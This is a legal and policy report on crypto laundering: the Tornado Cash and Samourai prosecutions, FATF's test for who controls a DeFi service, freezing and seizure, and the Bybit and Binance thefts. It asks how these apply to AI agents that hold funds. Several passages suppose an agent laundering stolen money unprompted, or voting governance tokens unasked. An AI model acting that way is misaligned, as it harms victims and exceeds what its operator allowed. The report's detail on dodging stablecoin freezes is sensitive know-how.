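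Storm asked the judge in September 2025 to acquit him despite the verdict. Prosecutors want to retry him on the two undecided charges, which could bring up to 40 years in prison. The judge heard arguments on his request in April 2026 but had not ruled by late August, when she set the retrial for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

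Storm's lawyers also rely on a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music. The decision helps him on one point, since it suggests that offering a service to everyone does not by itself make the provider complicit in what some customers do. But it is a copyright case, and the jury convicted Storm under a statute with its own definition of the crime.

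Storm has also complained of a double standard. According to court documents, Chainalysis, which helped the government build its case, worked as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022 to earn fees. This suggests that earning money from a mixer is not enough to get someone prosecuted, but it doesn't make Storm innocent, since the case against him rests heavily on what he knew and kept doing.

### The Samourai Wallet pleas

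Prosecutors charged Samourai's founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, in April 2024 with money laundering and unlicensed money transmitting. They alleged that criminals had laundered $100 million through the app's mixing feature. Their evidence included a private message in which Rodriguez described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin".

Both men pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but not to laundering. In November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison, the maximum for the offence, and Hill to four, and fined each $250,000. In December President Trump said he would look at a pardon for Rodriguez. A pardon could free him but would not settle whether the law covers software like Samourai's. The guilty pleas also left that question open, because no appeals court had to consider it.

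### The unlicensed-transmission offence

The offence that caught all three men is section 1960 of the federal criminal code. It punishes anyone who knowingly runs, manages or owns all or part of an unlicensed money transmitting business. A business counts as unlicensed if it does any of the following:

- operates without a licence in a state that makes this a crime, whether or not the defendant knew of the requirement
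- fails to register with FinCEN as federal law requires
- moves money that the defendant knows came from a crime or will support one

The ban on knowingly transmitting criminal money can apply even to a business that has all its licences. This offence is also easier to prove than laundering in one respect, because prosecutors need not show that a payment was meant to hide anything. In May 2025 prosecutors dropped the part of Storm's charge about FinCEN registration and relied on the allegation that he knew the money was criminal.

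The statute defines money transmitting as transferring funds on behalf of the public "by any and all means". Storm's lawyers argued that nobody can transfer money without controlling it, and pointed to FinCEN's guidance, under which control matters for wallet companies. Before the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla held that the statute does not require control and that FinCEN's test for wallets did not apply to a mixer.

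To support this view, prosecutors had written that a USB cable transfers data and a frying pan transfers heat, although neither controls what it transfers. We wouldn't normally say, though, that the company that made the pan is in the business of transferring heat. The comparison explains how software might transfer money, but it doesn't show that the software's author does. To show that, prosecutors need the rest of Storm's conduct, such as paying for the website and collecting profits.

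In 2023, FinCEN staff told prosecutors that the Samourai app would probably not count as a money transmitter under the bureau's guidance, because it never took custody of users' coins. The prosecutors charged the founders anyway, and the defence learned of the conversation only in 2025. The staff's opinion was informal, and FinCEN's guidance doesn't bind a criminal court. Still, a developer who had read the guidance carefully could have reached the same conclusion as the staff.

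Both readings of the law have problems. If control is unnecessary, it is hard to explain why the offence excludes validators or internet providers, which also help to move the money. If control is essential, someone can openly run a profitable laundering service and avoid committing the offence by never holding a key. The requirement that the defendant knew about criminal money reduces the first problem, but it leaves honest developers unsure what to do when they read in the news that thieves have used their software.

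### Justice Department policy and developer-protection bills

The Justice Department has narrowed its use of the offence. In April 2025 the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, told prosecutors to stop targeting exchanges, mixers and offline wallets for what their users do, or for unwitting breaches of regulations. Storm's prosecution continued, and two weeks after his conviction Matthew Galeotti, then head of the department's criminal division, said that "writing code without ill intent is not a crime". He promised that the department would approve no new charges for moving money known to be criminal if the software was truly decentralised, only automated transfers between users, and gave no third party custody and control of their assets.

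Prosecutors must follow such a policy only while it is in force. The time limit for charging this offence is five years, so a future administration could still prosecute someone for software they run today. The phrase "truly decentralised" is also open to interpretation, since prosecutors argued that people were running Tornado Cash long after its pools could no longer be changed.

A statute would give developers more certainty. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act would stop federal and state authorities from treating developers as money transmitters if they cannot move users' crypto on their own. The House of Representatives included a version in the CLARITY Act, a broad bill on crypto markets that it passed in July 2025. Another House bill, introduced that August, would amend section 1960 to cover only people who control customers' money. In January 2026 Senators Cynthia Lummis and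 Ron Wyden introduced the developer protections separately in the Senate. None of these bills had become law by then, and any that Congress has not passed by the start of January 2027 will lapse.

The leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee objected in January 2026 that such protections would weaken the law against unlicensed transmitters. They have a point about Samourai, whose founders might have escaped the charge to which they pleaded guilty. But laundering would remain a crime whether or not the developer controlled the funds, so prosecutors could still charge a developer who conspired with thieves. Prosecutors would have to prove more than they did against Storm, whose jury could not agree on the charge of conspiracy to launder money.

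The test in the Senate bill would strengthen the argument that Coinbase and Circle are not money transmitters when they provide agent wallets, because both say they cannot spend a customer's money on their own.

### What carries over to AI agents

None of these judges was considering an AI agent. The most natural inference from their decisions is that putting a program beyond anyone's control can protect it from one kind of sanction, but the people who made and ran it can still be prosecuted.

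Even the protection for the program would help an agent less. The court protected the pool contracts but not the coins in them. If an agent in an enclave holds $40,000 for somebody on the sanctions list, the tokens are ordinary property and OFAC can block them, even if the code is protected. Most agents would not qualify for the protection anyway. The pools run on every computer that maintains Ethereum, whereas an agent is more like the vending machine, because its host can unplug it.

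The unlicensed-transmission offence concerns moving money for the public, so it does not cover an operator trading its own $40,000. An operator whose agent accepts coins from strangers and forwards them for a fee is in a worse position than Storm, because that agent holds the money as Blender did. The operator could argue that it lacked control over the money only if the agent alone could use the key, and a judge might well say that the operator had chosen this arrangement.

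Developers of agents have a better defence than developers of mixers. Every successful use of a mixer hides where money came from, whereas a trading agent has many uses and hides nothing unless somebody asks it to. A developer who publishes such an agent and later reads that a thief used it looks more like Cox than like Storm. The developer looks more like Storm if they also run the agents on rented servers, take a share of the earnings and carry on after the police report a particular theft.

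The analogy to Tornado Cash is weakest when an agent does something its developer did not intend. The Dutch court could say that Tornado Cash did what Pertsev had designed it to do, because fixed code treats every deposit alike. A language model may split stolen money among 50 wallets even if its developer never thought of laundering. Prosecutors could not then rely on the design, so they would have to show what the developer knew about the model's behaviour. Test results might provide that evidence. A developer who had seen the agent launder money in 30 of 1,000 trial runs, and released it without limits, would have trouble claiming not to have foreseen the laundering.

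## Decentralised finance and the search for a controller

Tornado Cash had pools that nobody could change, but people still ran its website and some other parts. Many services in decentralised finance (DeFi), which offers trading, lending and other financial services through smart contracts, are similarly mixed. A decentralised exchange, for example, may be a contract that holds a pool of two tokens and uses a formula to set the price from the amounts left in the pool. An agent may well use such an exchange to swap $2,000 of USDC for another token, and it can do so without needing a company to accept its order.

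In July 2026 FATF published a report on who should have AML duties for decentralised finance (DeFi) services. FATF looks for a controller, meaning a person with control or sufficient influence over the service. The report mentions AI only as a tool for criminals, but the same method may help to find the people behind an AI agent. DeFi is small, but FATF estimates that deposits were $86.6 billion in May 2026, about 85 per cent more than three years earlier.

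### Three classes of DeFi

FATF distinguishes the software from the "DeFi arrangement", which also includes the people, governance and operations that make the software useful. It sorts arrangements by who controls them.

| Class | Who is in control | Do FATF's standards apply? | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | People or companies that the authorities can identify | Yes | License or register them |
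| Centralised, with unidentified controllers | Somebody, but the authorities cannot tell who | Yes, but they may be unenforceable | Keep looking, and meanwhile treat the service as unregulated |
| Truly decentralised | Nobody | No | Rely on the regulated businesses around it |

In practice, regulators therefore treat a service with unidentified controllers much like one with no controller. But if those controllers have no licence, they are already breaking the law, and a regulator who later identifies them can act against them.

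FATF understands control as the ability to take key decisions. It adds that a controller may be someone who can materially influence the service "and/or" someone who derives significant economic benefit from it. A literal reading could include an investor who takes a large share of the fees but decides nothing. However, FATF excludes ordinary token holders who merely gain when the price rises.

Services are less clear-cut than the three classes suggest. Jiang (2026) argues in *Crypto Money Laundering* that decentralisation is a spectrum, and that a project's development, governance and operation can each be more or less centralised. Perhaps only Bitcoin comes close to the decentralised end. FATF partly allows for this by accepting that one service can have several controllers, each running a different component, and that sharing control does not reduce anyone's duties. But a regulator must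 still decide whether a person's influence is "sufficient", and FATF sets no threshold.

### Signs of control on the blockchain

Suppose a decentralised exchange holds $50 million of its users' tokens. FATF would first ask whether anyone can upgrade it. Developers often build a contract in two parts, a permanent address that users deal with and a pointer to the code that runs the exchange. Anyone who can change the pointer can replace the code, possibly with a version that sends them the $50 million. FATF usually treats secret access as control, but may not treat a publicly disclosed emergency pause button that way.

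FATF uses SafeMoon, a token with more than two million investors, as its example of hidden control. The token's original developer told investors the funds supporting trade in it were locked. According to the investigation, the developer and two associates had kept access to these funds and made over $7 million.

A person may also have control without being able to replace the code. If a lending contract requires $150 of collateral for every $100 borrowed, someone who can raise the requirement to $200 can force the sale of borrowers' collateral. So can someone who chooses the contract's "oracle", its source of outside data such as prices, and can override it with a false price. FATF treats the power to set such parameters, select the oracle or decide who may use the service as a sign of control.

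Fees are another clue to who controls the exchange. If it handles $10 million of trades a day and sends 0.05 per cent of this to one address, the owner of that address earns $5,000 a day. Investigators can follow the address, although receiving fees doesn't prove that its owner makes decisions.

Many services let holders of a governance token vote on changes. Suppose there are 10 million tokens and holders use 8 per cent of them in a typical vote. A founder with 450,000 tokens, or 4.5 per cent of the total, then casts 56 per cent of the 800,000 votes. FATF warns that a founder can also spread tokens across wallets that appear unrelated, or collect the voting rights of holders who don't want to vote.

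Anyone can check these signs on the ledger, but they usually lead to an address rather than a name, so FATF also looks for evidence elsewhere.

### Signs of control outside the blockchain

Some contracts require several people to sign before their code or treasury can change, and FATF regards these signatories as likely controllers. It also looks for companies and foundations that employ the main developers, own the intellectual property or pay the bills. Someone who only contributes code is not necessarily a controller, but someone who sets the development plan and decides when to release new versions may be.

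Website operators matter because most people reach a contract through a website or app. FATF lists control over branding and public messages as a possible sign of influence. This seems like weak evidence by itself, since a volunteer might run a project's social media account without any say in its code or money. It would be more persuasive if the same person also held a key or received the fees.

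Investigators can identify the people in these roles by combining forum posts and voting records with seized messages and reports from exchanges. FATF lets each country choose and weigh its own criteria for deciding whether a service has a controller. This avoids a checklist that developers could easily design around, but two countries could reach different conclusions about the same service.

### Regulating the businesses around a service

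When a regulator finds no controller, FATF's fallback is to put duties on businesses that deal with the service. Stablecoin issuers can freeze their tokens, and FATF estimates that stablecoins make up 90 per cent of the crypto in DeFi. Exchanges can check customers when money enters or leaves. Banks and exchanges that deal directly with an unregulated service should themselves identify the service's users. As a last resort, a government can ban a service that refuses to cooperate.

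Regulators could also place duties on whoever runs the website for a decentralised service. In December 2025, a working group of Japan's financial regulator suggested that companies offering apps for decentralised exchanges might have to identify their users and explain the risks. The group thought existing law might not cover developing and launching the exchanges' smart contracts.

This approach works better for people than for agents. Few people want to write their own transactions, so most use a website, but software can call the contract directly. FATF acknowledges that the website is optional and that users who can spend crypto directly may have less reason to go through an exchange. An agent that buys computing with stablecoins and trades through contracts could avoid both websites and exchanges, leaving the stablecoin issuer as the only business on FATF's list that could intervene.

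Jiang objects on a more basic level that AML rules depend on the intermediaries that decentralised systems are designed to remove. She would instead use blockchain analysis and digital identities, keeping small payments pseudonymous and requiring verified identity for larger ones. FATF also encourages developers to build checks into contracts, such as requiring proof of a KYC check before certain transactions, but developers cannot add these to existing contracts whose code cannot be changed.

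### What countries have done

In FATF's 2026 survey, 44 of the 142 countries and territories that responded said their measures against crypto risks applied to DeFi. Only four required licences or registration, and two had granted any. One reported taking enforcement action.

Only 26 of the 142 countries had assessed the risks of DeFi, and 132 had not identified any service in their territory that qualified for regulation. In the news release for its DeFi report, FATF (2026) gives almost the same figure, 132 of 143, but describes these more harshly as countries that have not yet implemented the standards for such services. The 20 largest services account for over 70 per cent of DeFi activity, so many countries may have none to license. But since so few have assessed the risks, some may have found no services because they did not look carefully.

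FATF describes one licensed service, DerivaDex in Bermuda. Its trial licence limits it to 1,000 active users. DerivaDex holds no customer funds and pays another company to check customers' identities, which shows that a DeFi service can do KYC without taking custody of customers' money. However, DerivaDex itself applied for the licence and told the regulator how it was governed, so Bermuda did not have to search for a controller.

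### The Ooki DAO case

The Ooki DAO case began with an ordinary company, bZeroX, owned by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner. It ran a leveraged trading service on Ethereum. A trader could put up ether as collateral and, if ether rose in price, gain five times the increase. The company advertised on its website that customers did not have to go through any identity checks.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, set out the facts in *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner*. Many of them match the signs that FATF later listed. Only the founders held administrator keys, which let them rewrite the contracts, suspend trading and direct the money in them. They used the keys several times to pause trading. The company also ran the website and had collected about $550,000 in fees by August 2021.

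That month, the founders transferred the keys to a DAO, whose token holders would vote on decisions. Kistner told users that if regulators demanded compliance, the founders would be unable to do anything, because "we've given it all to the community". A day or so after the transfer, the founders proposed a budget for the DAO, and the token holders approved it. The DAO later renamed itself Ooki DAO.

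In September 2022 the founders and their company agreed to pay $250,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The CFTC treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that pursues a common purpose without forming a company. It reasoned that anyone who had voted with their tokens was a member, and that members of such a group are personally liable for its debts if it operates for profit. It was unclear whether holding a token without voting also made someone a member.

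The CFTC sued the DAO itself at the same time, but the DAO had no office or director to receive the papers. The CFTC delivered them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum, according to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022). The judge, William Orrick, later required the CFTC to serve two token holders whose identities it knew as well.

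Several organisations, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told the court that Ooki DAO was a technology and not an entity that anyone could sue. National Law Review's *Ooki DAO Person Can Be Sued* reports that Judge Orrick disagreed because the CFTC wanted to regulate the token holders who controlled the software, not the software itself.

Nobody appeared in court for the DAO. In Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, a lawyer at the investment company Grayscale suggested that this was because anyone who defended the DAO might establish that they were a member and so become personally liable.

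In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment against the DAO, ordered it to pay $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading in markets regulated by the CFTC. The court also ordered American web hosts and domain registrars, once they received notice, to take down the DAO's trading pages, which were the usual way to reach its smart contracts. It did not order anyone to remove the contracts themselves from Ethereum.

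The CFTC (2023) called the decision "precedent-setting" because it held that a DAO was a "person" under derivatives law. FATF rightly says the decision carries limited weight as precedent. In a default judgment, a court generally accepts the plaintiff's factual claims as true, and no defendant disputes the law. Other courts are free to disagree. Orrick's earlier ruling that the CFTC could sue the DAO is somewhat stronger precedent, because outside groups had argued the other side.

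The case was also unusually easy because the founders' names were public, they kept making proposals after the transfer, and one of them had explained the transfer's purpose on a public call. A founder who said less and used several anonymous wallets would be much harder to connect to the votes.

### Opyn, ZeroEx and Deridex

A year later the CFTC (2023) settled charges against three more DeFi operators, the American companies Opyn, ZeroEx and Deridex. Opyn and Deridex had each developed and launched contracts for trading derivatives. The CFTC charged both with failing to register and with lacking the customer identification programme that US AML law requires of brokers in these markets. Johnson (2023) noted in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson* that the CFTC had never before charged a DeFi operator with failing to register as a trading venue. Deridex paid $100,000, according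 to Morgan Lewis' *CFTC’s Message to DeFi Platforms* (2023).

Opyn tried to keep Americans out by blocking US internet addresses, but Proskauer's *CFTC Wades into DeFi Enforcement Again* reports that the CFTC found this insufficient. Such a block would be even less useful against agents, because an American's agent can run on a rented server abroad and appear to be a foreign user.

The charge against ZeroEx went furthest. In *CFTC Charges DeFi Developers With Facilitating Off-Exchange Trading*, Drylewski, Levi and colleagues (2023) read it as a sign that a platform may be liable merely for letting people trade leveraged tokens that others created. But the companies settled, as in the bZeroX case, so no court tested the CFTC's reasoning. All three cases also began with a registered company, which is the easiest kind of controller to find.

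### Who controls the $40,000 agent

No regulator has applied FATF's signs of control to an AI agent, so what follows is inference. An investigator looking into the agent with $40,000 would mainly want to know who can change its instructions, who receives its profits, and who pays for its servers.

The power to change an agent's instructions corresponds to upgrade rights and parameter setting in a DeFi protocol. The operator can rewrite the agent's goal, raise its spending cap or replace its model. An AI company that updates the model may also change how the agent trades, but it serves many customers and cannot direct this agent's money, so calling it a controller would be hard to justify. A wallet company that can veto payments has more influence, though its veto may resemble the emergency powers that FATF does not always treat as control.

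Investigators can trace profits by following the fees. If an agent sends $500 a month to an address at an exchange, the exchange should know whose account it is. If the profits stay in the wallet, investigators would have to find out who could withdraw them.

Paying for servers is weaker evidence of control, because an employee or a friend could pay the bill. Tracing the payment may still be the quickest way to find a name, since a hosting company that takes card payments has billing records. A developer who pays in crypto may leave only an email address.

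A trader might write an AI agent's instructions, while an investor takes its profits and a developer pays for its server. Under FATF's approach, all three could be controllers if their influence is great enough, so a regulator need not choose between them.

| Arrangement | Who can change the instructions? | Who receives the profits? | Who pays for the servers? | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
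| Named company, provider-shared or operator-held key | The company | The company | The company | Centralised |
| Anonymous developer, operator-held key | The developer | An address without a known owner | The developer, in crypto | Centralised, with an unidentified controller |
| Enclave-held key, program that developers can replace | The developers | Whoever the program pays | The developers or the agent | Centralised, whether or not the developers are known |
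| Enclave-held key, program that nobody can replace | Nobody | The agent's own wallet | The agent | Possibly truly decentralised |

Two agents could use the same software and both have operator-held keys, but belong in different classes because only one operator gave a name. AIXBT, for example, clearly had somebody in control, even though its maintainer used a pseudonym. Agents run by unidentified people need no special hardware, so they are probably a more immediate problem than agents that nobody controls.

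Even the agent in the last row is a doubtful case. The company that hosts it can switch it off, and FATF lists the ability to pause or terminate a service among a controller's powers. But FATF generally leaves infrastructure providers outside its standards, and a host that knows nothing about the wallet does not decide what happens to the money.

### When the agent is only a customer

FATF's test is meant to identify the people responsible for a service that others use. An agent that trades its operator's own $40,000 on a decentralised exchange is a customer of that exchange and provides no such service, so its operator is not a VASP. By the same reasoning, a person who deposits savings in a lending contract does not become a provider of DeFi services.

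The objection is correct about AML duties. The comparison becomes direct if the agent takes money from 200 customers, since a regulator could then ask the same three questions to find out who needs a licence. For an agent with no customers, the questions still help a prosecutor or a victim find out whose agent made a payment, though the answer creates no duty to carry out KYC.

An agent could also make its operator a controller of somebody else's service. Suppose the agent buys 450,000 governance tokens of the exchange described earlier for $36,000. If turnout stays at 8 per cent of all tokens, the agent can decide most votes on a service that holds $50 million. Under FATF's approach, its operator might then have sufficient influence over the exchange. Under the CFTC's reasoning in the bZeroX order, voting could also make the operator a member of the DAO and personally liable for its debts.

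The CFTC's definition covers people who join voluntarily, so the operator might reply that it never chose to vote. That would be a reasonable defence if the operator had told the agent only to trade and the agent had started voting unprompted. It would be much weaker if the operator had told the agent to use its tokens in whatever way made the most money.

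## Tracing, freezing and seizing the funds

Investigators can trace an agent's money from one address to the next and ask a company to freeze it without knowing who controls the agent. They may identify that person later or not at all. Suppose the $40,000 in the agent's wallet came from a theft, and the police have only the victim's wallet address and the date.

### How investigators group addresses

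An analyst first works out which addresses have the same owner. On Bitcoin, the main method looks for payments that draw on several addresses. If a wallet pays 1 bitcoin with 0.6 from one address and 0.5 from another, it must sign with both keys, so the same person probably controls both addresses. If the second address later pays jointly with a third, the third probably belongs to that person too. The change from the first payment, roughly 0.1 bitcoin, is another clue, because change usually goes to a new address that the payer controls.

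An ordinary Ethereum payment comes from a single address, so analysts rely on patterns of behavior: who sent an address its first ether for network fees, which wallets pay into the same exchange account, and whether a sum that leaves one blockchain soon appears on another. The first of these clues is missing for agents that pay only through x402, because their addresses can hold USDC for months without receiving any ether.

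The analyst then needs to find out who controls each group of addresses. Tracing companies such as Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs link addresses to names by opening accounts at exchanges, buying from illegal markets and reading court files. Once one address is identified, the analyst can attribute the whole group to the same owner.

### How often the groups are wrong

In 2013 the computer scientist Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues estimated that a simple version of the method based on change picked the wrong address about 13 per cent of the time. They reduced this to 0.17 per cent by making an exception for a gambling site and waiting a week before deciding. Even then, their software put the exchange Mt. Gox and the drug market Silk Road in one group of 1.6 million keys. A single wrong link can merge two huge groups, so even a low error rate per link may seriously distort the overall grouping.

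The method based on joint signatures fails for coinjoins, which are joint transactions like those Samourai arranged for its users. Analysts can exclude the coinjoins they recognise, but if they miss one, they mistake strangers for one person.

Outsiders have more trouble judging commercial tools, because they seldom know who owned the addresses. Before the Bitcoin Fog trial, a Chainalysis investigator testified that she knew of no scientific study of the accuracy of the company's software. The courts accepted the evidence anyway. Police get some support for a trace each time an exchange's answer about an account fits it. But they learn little this way about addresses the software missed, because nobody asks about those.

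Even with perfect groups, an analyst has to decide which dollars are stolen once they mix with others. Suppose the agent's wallet holds $38,000 of legitimate money, receives $2,000 of stolen money and then pays a seller $10,000. If any contact with crime taints the whole wallet, the entire $10,000 is suspect. If the taint spreads in proportion, only $500 (5 per cent) is. If the money that arrived first also leaves first, a rule that English courts have applied to some bank accounts since 1816, the seller received no stolen money. The ledger is the same in each case, so the choice between these rules is legal or practical.

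### From an address to a name

An exchange usually gives each customer a separate deposit address. When the police trace funds to one of these addresses, they can ask the exchange for the customer's identity document, login records and bank details. They also need the exchange to tell them where the money went next, because the exchange pools deposits and pays withdrawals from shared wallets, so nobody can follow one customer's money through it on the blockchain.

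A purchase can also reveal who holds stolen coins. In 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein stole 119,754 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. He and his wife spent a little of it on gift cards, which helped US agents connect the coins with the couple. The agents arrested them in February 2022, five and a half years after the theft. The evidence was still on the ledger, whereas a bank might have deleted its records by then.

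### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

To freeze the agent's $40,000, Circle signs an instruction that adds the agent's address to the USDC contract's list of blocked addresses. On Ethereum this typically takes effect within a minute. Circle must repeat this on every other blockchain where the owner holds USDC. If the money has entered a lending or trading contract, blocking that contract's address would freeze every other user's USDC too.

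Deciding to freeze funds takes much longer than freezing them, because somebody must first trace the money and convince the issuer. Circle generally waits for a court order or similar legal demand, while Tether, which issues the largest dollar stablecoin, USDT, often acts on a police request. Tether has also required several approvals on the blockchain before a freeze, so owners who were watching could see it coming. The compliance company AMLBot calculated in 2025 that, since 2017, people had moved about $78 million out of wallets between the first approval and the freeze. In one case, the gap was 44 minutes.

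According to AMLBot, Tether froze about $3.3 billion at more than 7,000 addresses from 2023 to 2025, while Circle froze about $109 million at 372. Tether has more tokens in circulation, but that explains only a small part of the thirtyfold difference, so the companies' policies probably matter more. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law that takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers to be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order.

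### How police seize crypto

A freeze leaves the tokens where they are, so the police still have to seize them. To do that, they usually need the private key or the help of a custodian or the issuer.

In the Bitfinex case, agents decrypted a file in Lichtenstein's online storage that contained the keys to about 94,000 bitcoin, and moved the coins to a government wallet. German prosecutors, however, said in 2021 that a fraudster had served his sentence without giving them the password to more than 1,700 bitcoin. Police who find a key have to move the money immediately, because an accomplice with a copy could move it first.

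A custodian such as an exchange can transfer a customer's balance when a court orders it. An issuer can replace the money even without the key. Tether, for example, can use a function in its contract to destroy frozen tokens, then issue the same number to the police or the victim.

The authorities also need a court's permission to keep the money. After the Binance theft of October 2026, the US government obtained authorisation to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion (Associated Press, *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency*, 2026). In such cases a judge then decides who has a legitimate claim. On 23 November, less than four weeks after the theft, the Justice Department announced a forfeiture action for over $1.1 billion (*United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). Thompson's *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance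 Hack* (2026) identifies the coins as USDC that Circle had frozen.

American prosecutors can bring a civil forfeiture case against the property itself, without convicting or even identifying the thief. They could presumably do the same with money in an agent's wallet when nobody can find the operator. They also wouldn't have to prove what a person intended by an agent's payment, though they would still have to show that the money is connected to a crime.

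### The agent's $40,000 in three forms

How the police would get the $40,000 depends on the asset as well as the key. The table entries are inferences from how the wallets and tokens work.

| | USDC in the agent's wallet | Ether in the agent's wallet | Balance at an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could stop a payment** | Circle, and any wallet company that must co-sign | Only a wallet company that must co-sign, or whoever controls the agent | The exchange |
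| **Seizure with a provider-shared key** | Through Circle, or with the operator's login and the wallet company's help | With the operator's login and the wallet company's help | Through the exchange |
| **Seizure with an operator-held key** | Through Circle, or with the key | Only with the key | Through the exchange |
| **Seizure with an enclave-held key** | Through Circle | Fails, unless the program allows withdrawals or somebody can replace it | Through the exchange |

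The exchange balance is the easiest to seize, because the agent can only send instructions to the exchange. Ether controlled by a key held in an enclave is the hardest. Police who seize and unplug the server may stop the thief from using the $40,000, but they could not return it to the victim.

An agent can also avoid a freeze by swapping its USDC for ether before Circle acts. Suppose it swaps $40,000 on a decentralised exchange that holds $25 million of each token and sets the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. The agent would receive about 0.16 per cent less ether than at the starting price, a loss of $64, and would also pay a trading fee. A thief who fears a freeze therefore has little reason to keep the funds in a stablecoin.

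### Bybit

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion, almost all of it in ether, from the exchange Bybit. They had altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers, so the staff signed a different transaction from the one they saw. By 20 March the hackers had converted about 86 per cent of the ether into bitcoin, according to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou.

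Investigators could see most of this as it happened but could stop very little of it. In April Zhou reported that 68.6 per cent of the money was still traceable, 27.6 per cent had "gone dark" (investigators had lost the trail), and 3.8 per cent was frozen. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), a blog post that collects figures from tracing companies, notes that more than $1 billion later went dark. So the share that investigators can trace shrinks as laundering continues.

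### Binance

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) attributes the theft to the North Korean group TraderTraitor, which the FBI also blames for the Bybit theft. North Korea denies involvement. Matthews's *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (2026) reported that Binance first suspected the hackers had got in through a software engineer's laptop. After a later investigation, Binance described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of its own AI tools. That tool helped the thieves get in, but there is no evidence that an AI agent laundered the money.

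Most of the money left Binance within about 20 minutes of 20:05 UTC. Tether froze 971 million USDT at 21:01, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, according to TRM figures that Novaknown repeats. The thieves could therefore have moved these tokens for nearly an hour. By half past midnight, the issuers had frozen about $2.7 billion, or 42 per cent of the total.

| | Bybit | Binance |
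|---|---|---|
| **Stolen** | About $1.5 billion | About $6.3 billion |
| **Main assets** | Ether | Stablecoins, ether, bitcoin and other tokens |
| **Frozen early on** | About $43 million, or 3 per cent, in the first weeks | About $2.7 billion, or 42 per cent, in four and a half hours |
| **Later count** | 3.8 per cent frozen and 27.6 per cent untraceable after two months | Over $2.9 billion frozen, seized or returned after 25 days |

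Novaknown argues that the gap arose because Binance's loss included more tokens with an issuer, not because of the response. This explains most of the gap, but speed still mattered for the stablecoins. The thieves sold about 48 million RLUSD, Ripple's dollar stablecoin, before the company froze the rest.

They also took large losses to avoid further freezes. They spent about 325 million USDT on ether, at about $2,650 per ether, when the market price was no more than $2,350. They deposited another 60 million USDT on the lending service Aave and borrowed ether worth about $46 million. An honest borrower would repay the loan to recover the deposit, but a thief who expects a freeze can keep the ether and never repay. Someone laundering $40,000 would not face such losses, because the market can absorb a trade that small.

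Some of the stolen ether could be seized because it was on Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum and has a committee with emergency powers. The committee moved 8,426 ether out of the thieves' wallet without their signature. An agent that keeps ether on such a network is therefore more exposed to seizure than one that keeps it on Ethereum itself.

About $3.4 billion remained outside official control in late November. Chainalysis and Elliptic estimated that more than $600 million had passed through THORChain, a decentralised exchange that swaps coins between blockchains, and Elliptic found that $342 million had gone through a coinjoin service (AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026)). The THORChain figure may count some money twice. Together these sums are less than a third of the total, so investigators can probably still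 trace much of the rest, though they can't seize it.

The FBI had publicly asked THORChain's operators to block the thieves' addresses. According to its website, THORChain does not censor transactions, and its co-founder Chad Barraford replied that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. TRM estimates that THORChain earned up to $1 million in fees from the stolen funds.

The recovery figures understate how well customers fared. Binance said on 12 November that it had replaced all the stolen assets, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. The victim of a $40,000 theft has no similar reserve to cover the loss. They also can't expect the Secret Service to call an issuer within minutes, so they would probably recover a much smaller share of the stolen funds than Binance did.

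### How much illicit crypto there is

Tracing companies also estimate the total amount of illicit crypto. They list addresses they can connect to crime, find the other addresses in the same groups, and add up the money these received during the year. Aldasoro and colleagues cite $51.3 billion for 2024, with stablecoins making up about 63 per cent of illicit transactions. For 2025, TRM estimated $158 billion, and Chainalysis estimated $154 billion, 84 per cent of it in stablecoins.

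Chainalysis attributes much of the jump to sanctioned organisations and countries, including a rouble stablecoin that handled over $93 billion. Most of those payments count as illicit because sanctions cover those involved, and many would otherwise be ordinary trade, so the jump does not mean that crime tripled in a year.

Aldasoro and colleagues consider the 2024 figure a lower bound because it includes only known addresses and leaves out crypto used to launder the proceeds of other crimes, such as drug dealing. Companies tend to raise their estimates for past years as they identify more addresses. Money that an agent laundered without attracting attention would not be counted until somebody linked its wallet to a crime.

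### What an agent adds to automated laundering

Launderers already move money at machine speed. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Elliptic counted about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions across 11 blockchains, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate, moving it through 12,000 wallets would take about three and a half days without a break. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson described the laundering as "on autopilot" but thought people were overseeing ordinary automation rather than using an AI agent.

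An AI agent would therefore add little speed, and its main advantage would be that it could adapt. Chainalysis's Pierce Vaughn told Greig that the thieves had procedures ready, so that each new deposit triggered the next step. Someone has to write such procedures in advance, and they can fail when a service closes or a route becomes too expensive. An agent might read about the closure and find another route by itself. This would matter most to small-time criminals who can't afford professional launderers. It would matter less to a North Korean team, which has engineers and, according to the threat researcher Michael Barnhart, quickly hands its stolen funds to Chinese networks that take over the risk.

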